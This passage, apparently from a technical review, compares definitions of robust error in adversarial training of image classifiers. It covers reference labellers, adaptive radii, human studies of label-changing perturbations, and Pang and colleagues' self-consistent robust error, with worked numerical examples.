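Suggala and colleagues also examine when the older definition still leads to Bayes classifiers. They first drop the requirement that $g$ keep its label, so the classifier must output $g(x)$ throughout $B(x)$. By Theorem 2, the minimisers are still Bayes classifiers if the data satisfy a margin condition: with probability 1, an input has no point within $\epsilon$ at which the Bayes classifier outputs a different label. Theorem 3 gives the same result with the label $y$ drawn from the data in place of $g(x)$. At $\lambda=1$, the objective in Theorem 3 is the one that Mądry and colleagues minimise, with the 0-1 loss or the logistic loss as $L$.

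The margin condition amounts to hard-label invariance, the assumption that the most probable label stays the same throughout $B(x)$. The probabilities may vary, so a picture whose chance of being a cat falls from 90% to 60% within $B(x)$ still satisfies the condition.

Without the margin condition, the minimisers stop being Bayes classifiers once $\lambda$ is large enough (Theorem 4). Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The label is $+1$ with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand square. The Bayes classifier separates the squares along the vertical axis and has a clean error of 30%. The nearest edge of each square is at distance 1 from that axis, so the margin condition holds for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to $\epsilon=1$. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000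 examples had a clean error of 30% as long as $\epsilon\le1$. For larger $\epsilon$, the error could rise above 30% if $\lambda$ was large.

For $\epsilon$ between 1 and 3, the adversary can push a share $(\epsilon-1)/2$ of the inputs across the axis, so the standard robust error of the Bayes classifier is $0.3+0.7(\epsilon-1)/2$. A classifier that always outputs the same label has a robust error of 0.5. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.57, this classifier does better on the standard objective than the Bayes classifier, even though it ignores the input.

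Whether photographs satisfy the margin condition is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite a 2018 user study by Sharif and colleagues, which suggests that CIFAR-10 violates the condition for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations larger than about 0.1, roughly three times the usual 8/255. Suggala and colleagues considered the question open for perturbations of the usual size.

### Why adversarial training is still needed

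Suggala and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce classifiers that are fragile under their definition, even when clean accuracy is close to the maximum. This can happen even though Theorem 1 seems to make adversarial training unnecessary when there is only one Bayes classifier, since ordinary training would find that classifier with unlimited data and unlimited models.

A restricted model is enough to cause this. In the paper's example, two Gaussian classes have means that differ equally in every one of $d$ coordinates, and the model must be a linear classifier that uses only the first half of the coordinates. The best such classifier has 84% clean accuracy, against 92% for the Bayes classifier. The adversary can lower every coordinate in the first half and raise every coordinate in the second half by the same amount. The Bayes classifier weights all coordinates equally, so the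 two changes cancel and the reference label stays the same. Only the first change affects the restricted classifier. Perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$ can make it disagree with the reference on more than 95% of inputs.

Small weight errors left by training can also make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose a Bayes classifier uses a few informative features and has 99.9% clean accuracy, and the data contain another 10,000 features that are pure noise with variance 1. A trained classifier uses the same informative features but also puts a weight of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ on each noise feature. If the score for the correct class averages 9 with a standard deviation of 3 before the noise is added, the noise raises the standard deviation to 3.2 and lowers clean accuracy only to 99.8%. An adversary who shifts each noise feature by 0.18 can lower the score by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.18=18$. The average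 score then drops from 9 to $-9$, and the trained classifier is wrong on nearly every input. The reference label does not change, because the Bayes classifier ignores the noise features.

In other cases, more than one classifier is Bayes optimal for the data. Some features may always be zero in real data, for example because the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Gradient descent then never changes the weights on those features, even with more data of the same kind, so they keep their random starting values. These weights don't affect predictions on clean inputs, but an adversary can make those features nonzero and exploit the random weights. Suggala and colleagues prove that gradient descent can end at a Bayes-optimal classifier with very high adversarial risk.

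### Letting the required radius vary

A single $\epsilon$ for the whole dataset is too large where classes lie close together and needlessly small where they are far apart. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with two pairs of points. One pair is 0.2 apart with different labels, so the classifier can be robust up to a radius of 0.1. The other pair is 1.1 apart, which would allow a radius of 0.55. If the required radius is 0.1 everywhere, a boundary can meet the requirement while passing much closer to the second pair than necessary.

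They define an adaptive robust loss instead. For each input $x$, this loss uses the largest ball around $x$ in which the Bayes classifier outputs a single label. A classifier $h$ incurs a loss at $(x,y)$ if it misclassifies $x$ or changes its output anywhere in that ball. The Bayes classifier never changes its output within these balls, so its adaptive robust error equals its clean error.

Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real data, so the practical version uses distances between training examples. If the nearest example with a different label is at distance $\rho$, the classifier has to be constant on the ball of radius $c\rho$ around the example. For $c\le\tfrac12$, balls with different labels never overlap. To train a classifier, one adds random points from each ball to the training set, with the label of the example at its center. Other researchers have since used a separate radius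 for each example in adversarial training.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that if each input has only one possible label, the clean error of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the augmented data still goes to zero as the number of examples grows. This classifier copies the label of the closest training example. The result also appears in the published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). It does not establish how fast the classifier becomes robust. The sufficient number of examples also contains a factor of $3^d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and this factor exceeds $10^{1400}$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates.

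Another of their results bounds how much clean accuracy is lost under the standard definition. If a share $s$ of inputs lies within radius $r$ of the Bayes classifier's boundary, the Bayes classifier's robust error at radius $r$ exceeds its clean error by at most $s$. The optimal robust classifier's robust error is no higher than the Bayes classifier's, and its clean error cannot exceed its own robust error, so it loses at most $s$ in clean accuracy relative to the Bayes classifier. If only 1% of inputs lie within $r$ of the boundary, the definition can lower clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, and any larger loss must come from the training data, the model or the algorithm.

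Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) independently reached a similar idea in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. Earlier work such as *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) had defined an optimal classifier for a fixed radius $r$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier has no fixed radius. It outputs the Bayes label where data occur and, elsewhere, the Bayes label of the nearest point where data occur. Each input $x$ has a robustness region $V_x$ containing all points closer to $x$ than to any input with the opposite Bayes label.

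This classifier is provably correct throughout $V_x$ as often as the Bayes classifier is correct at $x$. No classifier can match that accuracy with larger regions for every input, although another classifier may have larger regions for some inputs and smaller ones for others.

They also show how to learn the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. The $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest of $n$ training examples, reaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero. To reach the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier in general, $k$ also has to grow faster than $\log n$, because the vote has to be correct at every point of $V_x$ at once. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) shows that histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and vote within each cell, can converge to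 the Bayes classifier without becoming optimally robust, even when the classes are well separated.

The adaptive regions can be very small. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at $x$ has label 1 with probability $x$, the region for an input at 0.7 reaches down to 0.6, but the region for an input at 0.51 reaches down only to 0.505. These regions describe the data and do not limit the adversary, who can still move the second input by 0.02 and change the classifier's output, but the adaptive definitions no longer count that change as an error.

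### Two verdicts on the same perturbation

We can compare reference labellers exactly on the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which have one strong feature and many weak ones. Let $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, and let the adversary shift every weak feature by $2\eta=0.06$ against the label.

The log-odds of the original label $y$ are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other label. The Bayes classifier outputs $y$ when they are positive. For an input whose strong feature agrees with $y$, they are

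$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+2\eta\,y\sum_i x_i .$$

The first part is $\ln 19\approx2.9$. The sum over the weak features has mean $2\eta^2d=18$ and standard deviation $2\eta\sqrt d=6$. Before the attack, the log-odds therefore average about $+21$, or more than a billion to one in favour of $y$. The attack changes the mean of the sum from $18$ to $-18$, which lowers the average log-odds to about $-15$, or more than three million to one against $y$. The Bayes classifier then outputs the other label for 99.4% of these inputs.

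If the Bayes classifier defines the correct label, the perturbation has changed that label and so is not adversarial. Under this definition, the Bayes classifier has 99.9% clean accuracy and no adversarial risk, and the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved disappears. The adaptive definitions give the same result. A shift of about 0.035 in every weak feature reduces log-odds of 21 to zero, so the required radius for a typical input is well below 0.06.

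A judge who reads only the strong feature reaches the opposite conclusion. That feature is still $+1$ or $-1$, so the judge says the label is unchanged and the Bayes classifier has been fooled. With this judge as the reference in Suggala and colleagues' definition, the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk is about 94%. The judge is right 95% of the time and the Bayes classifier 99.9%, so the reference is not Bayes-optimal and the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy returns.

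Definitions tied to the data distribution face a serious objection. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers are too sensitive because datasets contain features that predict the label but are not robust. A Bayes classifier may use these features even when people cannot see them. A perturbation that nobody notices could then change the most probable label under $p_d$, and a definition with the Bayes classifier as reference would accept the new output as correct. For example, it might accept the label "frog" for a photograph of a ship.

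Using $p_d(y|x')$ is also a problem when an adversary alters the inputs, because it gives the label frequencies among unaltered inputs at $x'$. In the example, unaltered inputs with strongly positive weak features almost always have label $+1$, but if the adversary shifts every input, most inputs with such features have label $-1$. A classifier that follows $p_d$ would then do badly on the inputs it receives. The case for the standard definition is that the adversary alters the input after the label has been fixed, and altering a picture of a ship does not change what was photographed.

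The argument for the opposite view is strongest when the perturbation has removed the evidence for the original label. If a picture of a cat is altered until it shows only a dog, a classifier given only the altered picture can't be expected to label it a cat.

### Points where no data fall

In the artificial data, the strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$. The calculation above kept this feature fixed, but the adversary could also change it from 1 to 0.94. No unaltered input has a strong feature of 0.94. The conditional probability $p_d(y|x')$ is only defined where inputs can occur, so one may assign it any value there without changing the distribution of the data. Inputs also never occur in the gap between the two squares in Suggala and colleagues' example. Moving a classifier's boundary within that gap changes its margin but not its clean error.

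Most adversarial images probably fall in such places. Tramèr and colleagues assume that people can label many inputs that the data distribution cannot produce, because datasets are cleaned and standardised and because adversarial images may never arise naturally. This limits the argument that the human is the Bayes classifier. If people label every photograph consistently, the two agree on all photographs that can occur, but they may disagree on the altered ones, which are the inputs that matter for robustness. The self-consistent robust error of Pang and colleagues uses the label distribution at $x'$ as its target, so that distribution must be defined at the altered inputs too.

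Chowdhury and Urner, like Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, give each point where no data occur the label of the nearest point where data do occur. That label depends on how distance is measured, and pixel distances match human judgement poorly. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of the same $\ell_2$ size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds random noise, and people would relabel only the first.

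A better distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images that people put in the same class than to any image they put in a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would never make a mistake. Extending labels to unseen points therefore requires much the same knowledge that training is supposed to produce.

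### Perturbations that change what people see

Researchers can measure how people judge altered images, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the allowed perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

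| $\ell_\infty$ perturbation | Method | Digits whose human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

An adversary who could change about 25 pixels by any amount succeeded for 55% of the digits. A 2019 precursor, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describes a human study with the same design.

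The study also shows that a perturbation can change the correct label even when the classes in a dataset are well separated. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice 0.3, so by this measure perturbations of 0.3 cannot make the classes overlap. People still saw a different digit in 21% of the automatically altered images, because those images lie between the classes and do not occur in the dataset.

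Robust classifiers did worst on the digits that people relabelled. At a perturbation size of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. At 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certificate that 87% of test digits keep their correct test label under every perturbation of that size. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically valid, but it can guarantee the original label for an image that people now label differently.

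The perturbations on MNIST were at least ten times larger than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested that smaller size in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, about 28% of the failures and 7% of the test set.

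On about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. For example, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object. The correct label changed to another one only in the deceptive images, which make up under 3% of the test set.

On average, the three people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If they had labelled all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%. This is close to the roughly 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues predict robust accuracy would plateau with unlimited data and computing power.

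The human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack was designed to fool the network, and one aimed at people might change more labels. But the network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and some of those may be hard to recognise even without the attack. The estimate could also shift in either direction because there were only three raters, all from the research team.

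Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so label changes account for a minority of its failures. Even this gain may be too large, because some of the 727 removed images may have another perturbation that fools the network without changing the human label. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, those images would still count as failures.

Later studies add little evidence about how often the correct label changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations of 8/255 that fooled one type of classifier "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but it describes this as an observation and gives no rate. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images with perturbations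 from 1/255 to 8/255 had been altered, not what the images showed. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people were over 93% accurate at labelling images covered by geometric masks, so that attack mostly preserves the label, but it is not an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that greatly change the image for people but leave the model's label unchanged.

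None of these studies measures how much label changes reduce clean accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner's ceiling gives a rough idea if human judgment is the reference. The share of CIFAR-10 images within 8/255 of a different human label is probably no smaller than the share that turned deceptive, just under 3%, because the attack did not target people. The ceiling would then be at least about three points, so label changes could explain part of the lost clean accuracy, though this does not show that they do. They could only do so if training also produced such images. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example, a horse that looked like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack used in training, but they call their results on this point preliminary.

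## The self-consistent robust error

Unlike Chowdhury and Urner or Suggala and colleagues, who changed which perturbations count as errors, Pang and colleagues change the target at the perturbed point. They accept that the most probable label stays the same throughout $B(x)$, but object that the standard robust error also requires its probability to stay the same. If the probability that a picture shows a cat falls from 90% to 60% within $B(x)$, the standard robust error penalises a model that outputs both probabilities correctly.

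### The premises

The argument has four steps.

1. An accurate model is one with low standard error, as Pang and colleagues put it in their conference slides. By this measure, the most accurate model is $p_d$ itself.
2. A proper definition of robust error should also make $p_d$ an optimal model. Supervised learning treats $p_d$ as the thing to be learned, and a definition that prefers some other model contradicts this.
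3. The standard robust error generally does prefer some other model.
4. This mismatch is therefore "one of the essential reasons" for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

The second step is a judgement about what robustness is for, and someone who thinks of the adversary as altering a picture after its label is fixed has no reason to accept it. The third step is a mathematical claim, which a small example is enough to confirm. The fourth step is the doubtful one, because the first step measures accuracy by the whole set of probabilities, while clean accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability. A model can get the probabilities wrong and still have the highest possible clean accuracy.

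### Moving the target

The self-consistent robust error (SCORE) differs from the standard robust error in one symbol. The target is the label distribution at the perturbed point $x'$ instead of the one at the original point $x$:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

The proof that the true distribution is optimal takes two lines:

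- KL divergence is never negative, so $R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)\ge 0$ for every model.
- If $p_\theta=p_d$, the divergence is zero at every $x'$, so the maximum is zero and $R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=0$.

Pang and colleagues call this property self-consistency. They say the standard robust error encourages local invariance, meaning the same output at every point of $B(x)$, while SCORE encourages local equivariance, meaning an output that follows $p_d(y|x')$ as $x'$ changes. This use of "equivariance" is looser than the usual mathematical one, in which a function's output transforms along with its input under some group of operations, such as rotations.

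The proof does not depend on the shape or size of $B(x)$. Pang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because $B(x)$ could then be any set, such as all pictures with a similar meaning. Under the standard robust error, a set that contained the whole dataset would force the model to give every picture the same output. But this independence from $B(x)$ also means that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the optimal model under SCORE is the same for every perturbation limit $\epsilon$.

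### A two-point example

Pang and colleagues note that the optimal model under the standard robust error is hard to write down even for simple distributions. With only two inputs, we can work it out by hand. Let $a$ and $b$ be equally likely and lie in each other's perturbation sets, and let the adversary choose only between them. The true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at $a$ and 0.6 at $b$.

Take the true distribution as the model. At input $a$, the standard robust error compares the target 0.9 with the worse of the outputs 0.9 and 0.6. At $b$, it compares 0.6 with the worse of the same two outputs. The divergences, using natural logarithms, are

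$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}=0.226,\qquad 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1}=0.311,$$

and their average is 0.269. A model that outputs 0.75 at both points has divergences of 0.072 from the target at $a$ and 0.054 from the target at $b$, which average 0.063.

No model has a standard robust error below 0.063. The worst output for each input is at least as bad as the output at $a$, so a model's error is at least the average divergence of its output at $a$ from the two targets. That average is smallest when the output equals the mean of the targets, 0.75. The same reasoning applies to the output at $b$, so the constant model is the only optimum.

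SCORE reverses the ranking. The true distribution has an error of 0, while the constant model has an error of 0.072 because the adversary moves both inputs to $a$, where the model's output is furthest from the truth.

| Model | Output at $a$ | Output at $b$ | Standard robust error | SCORE | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.269 | 0 | 75% |
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 75% |

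The example confirms the third step of the argument but casts doubt on the fourth. Both models predict class 1 at both points, so they have the same clean accuracy, and neither model's predictions change under attack.

### Two toy experiments

Pang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a trained network. The task had two classes and a single number as input, which the adversary could move by up to 1 in either direction. They drew 60,000 training pairs and trained a small network with two hidden layers for 500 steps, once on the standard robust error and once on SCORE. Training on the standard robust error converged to probabilities that differed from the true ones. Training on SCORE came close to the true probabilities, and the researchers attribute the small remaining gap to the network's limited size.

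In a second experiment, they used only 6 training pairs and added a third network, trained on the standard error without an adversary. They report that SCORE uses the few examples better because it keeps the worst-case search of robust training while still targeting the true distribution.

Both experiments gave the training program the exact formula for $p_d(y|x)$, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible in practice. Having the formula also makes the second comparison uneven. SCORE can use the true probability anywhere in six intervals of length 2, which cover up to 12 units of the line, while the standard error uses only the 6 original points. Part of SCORE's advantage may therefore come from the extra information. Training with true probabilities at random points in the same intervals, but without a worst-case search, would separate the effect of this information from the effect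 of the search.

### What the maximum adds when data are few

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising SCORE and minimising the standard error both give $p_d$ wherever inputs occur, so the worst-case search adds nothing to ordinary training. Suggala and colleagues found the same problem with their definition when there is only one Bayes classifier. The argument for using the maximum therefore depends on what happens with a limited training set.

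Suppose the training inputs are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the average over them of the largest divergence within $B(x_i)$ is $s$. Then, for any choice of points $x_i'\in B(x_i)$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x_i')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x_i')\big)\le s.$$

By the definition of a maximum, the self-consistent robust error on the $n$ training inputs bounds the model's error on every dataset made by moving those inputs within their perturbation sets, including datasets that an adversary chooses. The standard error on the same inputs gives no such bound, because a flexible network can fit them and behave arbitrarily between them.

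Averaging the divergence over random perturbations would also constrain the model between the training inputs, but less tightly than taking the maximum. An average of 0.01 over a perturbation set still allows a divergence of 1 on 1% of the set.

The bound applies only to inputs inside the perturbation sets. At $\epsilon=8/255$ these sets are small compared with the distances between CIFAR-10 images, so most test images lie outside them. The bound also depends on the true probabilities at the perturbed points, which nobody knows for photographs and which the data may not define.

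### Matching the slope of the true probabilities

For small perturbations, one can see what SCORE asks of a model by looking at slopes. Theorem 4 of Pang and colleagues replaces KL divergence with the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let $c(x)$ be the most probable label under $p_d(y|x)$, and let the adversary's changes have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\epsilon$. Then

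$$R^{\ell_1}_{\text{SCORE}}=R^{\ell_1}_{\text{Standard}}+2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x p_d(c(x)|x)-\nabla_x p_\theta(c(x)|x)\big\|_q\Big]+o(\epsilon).$$

The gradients show how fast the true and the predicted probability of the top label change as the input changes. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the adversary's norm, so for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The term $o(\epsilon)$ becomes negligible relative to $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

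To first order, SCORE is therefore the ordinary error plus a penalty on the mismatch between two gradients. The same calculation for the standard robust error leaves out the true gradient, because the target does not move:

$$R^{\ell_1}_{\text{Madry}}=R^{\ell_1}_{\text{Standard}}+2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x p_\theta(c(x)|x)\big\|_q\Big]+o(\epsilon).$$

This penalty is smallest when the output is flat. Suppose the input is a single number, the true probability of class 1 is 0.75 at $x$ and rises by 0.5 per unit, and $\epsilon=0.1$. A model that outputs 0.75 everywhere within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has a standard robust error of 0 at $x$ and a SCORE of 0.1, while a model that matches the true probability there has a standard robust error of 0.1 and a SCORE of 0.

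The proof assumes that the model gives the top label less than its true probability and every other label more, so the $\ell_1$ distance can be written without absolute values. Since probabilities add up to one, the gradients over all labels add up to zero. The top label therefore accounts for half of the change in distance, which produces the factor of 2. The assumption is unnecessary with two classes, because the two probabilities always have equal and opposite errors. It is restrictive with ten, since a model may easily underestimate two labels at once.

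Pang and colleagues remark that the assumption holds trivially if one replaces $p_d(y|x)$ with a one-hot target, as supervised learning normally does, giving the training label probability 1 and all other labels 0. But if the target is one-hot throughout $B(x)$, its gradient is zero, and the penalty in Theorem 4 reduces to a penalty on the slope of the model's output. The difference between equivariance and invariance therefore disappears in the case where the assumption is easiest to justify.

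A model that matches the true gradient must still have an output that stays constant in some directions. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) splits each input into a signal, which depends on the label, and a distractor, which does not. It proves that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal model has no component along the distractor. The output of a model that matched the true gradient would therefore change with the object but not with, say, an irrelevant background.

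Suggala and colleagues derived a related contrast between the standard definition and their own, using the logistic loss. Under the standard definition, robustness adds at most $\lambda\epsilon$ times the average of the steepest slope of the classifier's score within the perturbation set to the objective. Under their definition, that bound still holds, but the added amount is also at most $2\lambda$ times the largest gap between the classifier's score and the reference labeller. A steep classifier can therefore have a low objective under their definition if it stays close to the reference. Because these are upper bounds, they suggest but don't prove which classifiers each definition favours.

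Pang and colleagues offer Theorem 4 as a possible explanation for why the input gradients of adversarially trained networks often trace recognisable shapes. They took an ImageNet network trained with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and marked the 10% of pixel positions with the largest gradient values. These positions tended to follow the shapes of objects. In the one-dimensional example, the mismatch between the two gradients also fell during the earlier part of training on the standard robust error. The link from standard training to SCORE relies on bounds between the two errors, which hold for distance measures.

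### Counting mistakes instead of measuring probabilities

Robust accuracy in published tests depends only on the predicted label. Write $\hat c(x')$ for the label that the model predicts at $x'$. Pang and colleagues give a version of each robust error that counts mistakes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf 1[\hat c(x')\neq c(x)]\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf 1[\hat c(x')\neq c(x')]\Big].$$

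The first expression corresponds to the standard robust error and the second to SCORE. Assuming hard-label invariance, so that $c(x')=c(x)$ throughout $B(x)$, makes the two expressions identical, and the true distribution has zero error on both. The researchers conclude that SCORE needs no new test and that AutoAttack results can be used as before.

They therefore blame the surrogate loss. Counting mistakes requires only that the top label stay the same, while the KL version requires that all the probabilities stay the same. They call the first requirement reasonable and the second "an overcorrection towards smoothness".

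The assumption that justifies the usual test also weakens the claim that the standard definition causes the loss of accuracy. The following deduction goes beyond what Pang and colleagues prove, and it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

An adversary can choose $x'$ at random according to some rule $\pi(x'|x)$ that uses only points in $B(x)$. The best such rule raises the loss exactly as much as always picking the worst point. For a finite number of inputs, the minimum over models and the maximum over rules can be taken in either order, because KL divergence is convex in the model's output and the average loss is linear in the rule. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) states a corresponding theorem for two classes and continuous inputs, with an adversary who knows the drawn label.

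Against a fixed rule, the best output at $x'$ is a weighted average of the label distributions of the inputs that the adversary moves there:

$$q(y|x')=\sum_x w(x)\,p_d(y|x),\qquad w(x)\propto p_d(x)\,\pi(x'|x).$$

In the two-point example, this average is 0.75. Under hard-label invariance, every input that can reach $x'$ has the same most probable label $c$. Each distribution in the average gives $c$ more probability than any other label, so the average does too. The model therefore predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier, although its probabilities are wrong.

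Averaging does not bring the hardest inputs closer to a mistake either. In the mixture, the lead of $c$ over another label is the weighted average of its leads at the individual inputs, so it is at least as large as the smallest of those leads. At $b$, the lead of class 1 over class 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

### Outputs that the worst case leaves open

The mixture formula determines the output only at points to which an optimal adversary moves some inputs. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs in a row, and the adversary can leave each one in place or move it to an immediate neighbour. The true probability of class 1 is 0.55 at the first, 0.55 at the second and 0.95 at the third. An optimal adversary can move all three to the second input, where the best output is the mean of these probabilities, 0.683. The third input must have the same output, although the adversary moves nothing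 there.

The output at the first input can vary somewhat without increasing the standard robust error. The model's output at the second input already has a divergence of 0.039 from the target 0.55. An output of 0.45 at the first input has a divergence of only 0.020 from that target, so it does not raise the maximum. A model with this output has the lowest possible standard robust error in its KL form, yet it predicts the wrong class at the first input. Its clean accuracy is 65.0%, compared with 68.3% for the Bayes classifier.

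Such a mistake is never necessary. If a model gives some label $y$ more probability than the true top label $c$ at $x'$, one can exchange the two probabilities. Every input that can reach $x'$ has $c$ as its more probable label, so the exchange does not increase any of the divergences there:

$$\text{reduction in KL}=\big(p_d(c|x)-p_d(y|x)\big)\ln\frac{p_\theta(y|x')}{p_\theta(c|x')}\ge0.$$

Among the best models, therefore, there is always one with the same clean accuracy as the Bayes classifier.

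In Mądry and colleagues' version, the adversary sees the drawn label, and the only optimal model in this example outputs 0.683 everywhere. If the output at the first input were 0.45, the adversary would send draws of class 1 there and draws of class 2 to the second input, and the loss would rise. The two versions of the standard robust error therefore have different sets of optimal models, although Pang and colleagues treat them as one objective.

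The margin theorems of Suggala and colleagues give a stronger result for two classes. Under their conditions, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, even when the adversary sees the label. The deduction above applies to any number of classes but guarantees only that at least one optimal model is as accurate as the Bayes classifier.

### Approaching the minimum

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so it also matters what happens as the loss approaches it. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) studies this for two classes and an adversary who knows the label. An adversarial Bayes classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes under attack. For a convex surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, and inputs with a continuous distribution, driving the worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the number of mistakes under attack to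 its minimum if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is essentially unique. "Essentially" means that any set lying between two optimal decision regions is also optimal.

This condition can fail. In a standard counterexample, the two classes are equally likely and spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, so the input gives no information about the label. A function equals $-1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $1/n$ everywhere else. As $n$ grows, its worst-case loss approaches the minimum. But an attacker can move any input either to the centre or to some other point, so the resulting classifier fails on all inputs under attack, while a constant classifier fails on half.

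Under hard-label invariance, the condition holds if exact ties between the two labels have probability zero. This follows from Frank's criterion, which requires ties to have probability zero under some optimal attack. Leaving the inputs unchanged is an optimal attack here, because an adversary who cannot change the Bayes label gains nothing against the Bayes classifier.

Hard-label invariance is sufficient but not necessary. Frank reports that for two normal distributions with the same variance and equal class sizes, the condition holds as long as $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means, even though some inputs always lie near the boundary. It also holds whenever the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. But another cited example has a unique Bayes classifier and no essentially unique adversarial Bayes classifier for any $\epsilon>0$.

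How close the loss must come to the minimum depends on how uncertain the labels are. For ordinary training with two classes, Frank bounds the excess error by a constant times the excess loss. With the logistic loss, the constant is about 2.7 if the more likely label always has a probability of at least 90%, and about 50 if that probability is always at least 60%. An excess loss of 0.001 therefore allows at most 0.3 extra percentage points of error in the first case and 5 in the second. Frank proves that linear bounds also hold for adversarial training when the labels remain similarly one-sided under an optimal attack. Even if the exact optimum keeps full accuracy, a model trained to slightly above the minimum loss can lose accuracy on ambiguous inputs.

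### How the definition could still reduce accuracy

The deduction fails if the most probable label changes within $B(x)$. Suppose the true probability of class 1 in the two-point example is 0.9 at $a$ but 0.4 at $b$. The optimum under the standard robust error is then a constant 0.65, which predicts class 1 at both points. Its clean accuracy is 65%, while a classifier that outputs the true distribution has 75%. The standard definition alone causes this 10-point loss.

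But the two ways of counting mistakes are no longer equivalent. The true distribution predicts different classes at $a$ and $b$, so an adversary can always make the prediction differ from the drawn label. The true distribution would therefore have 0% robust accuracy in a standard test, although its SCORE is zero. This means Pang and colleagues cannot both attribute the loss of accuracy to changes in the most likely label and rely on AutoAttack to evaluate SCORE as they define it.

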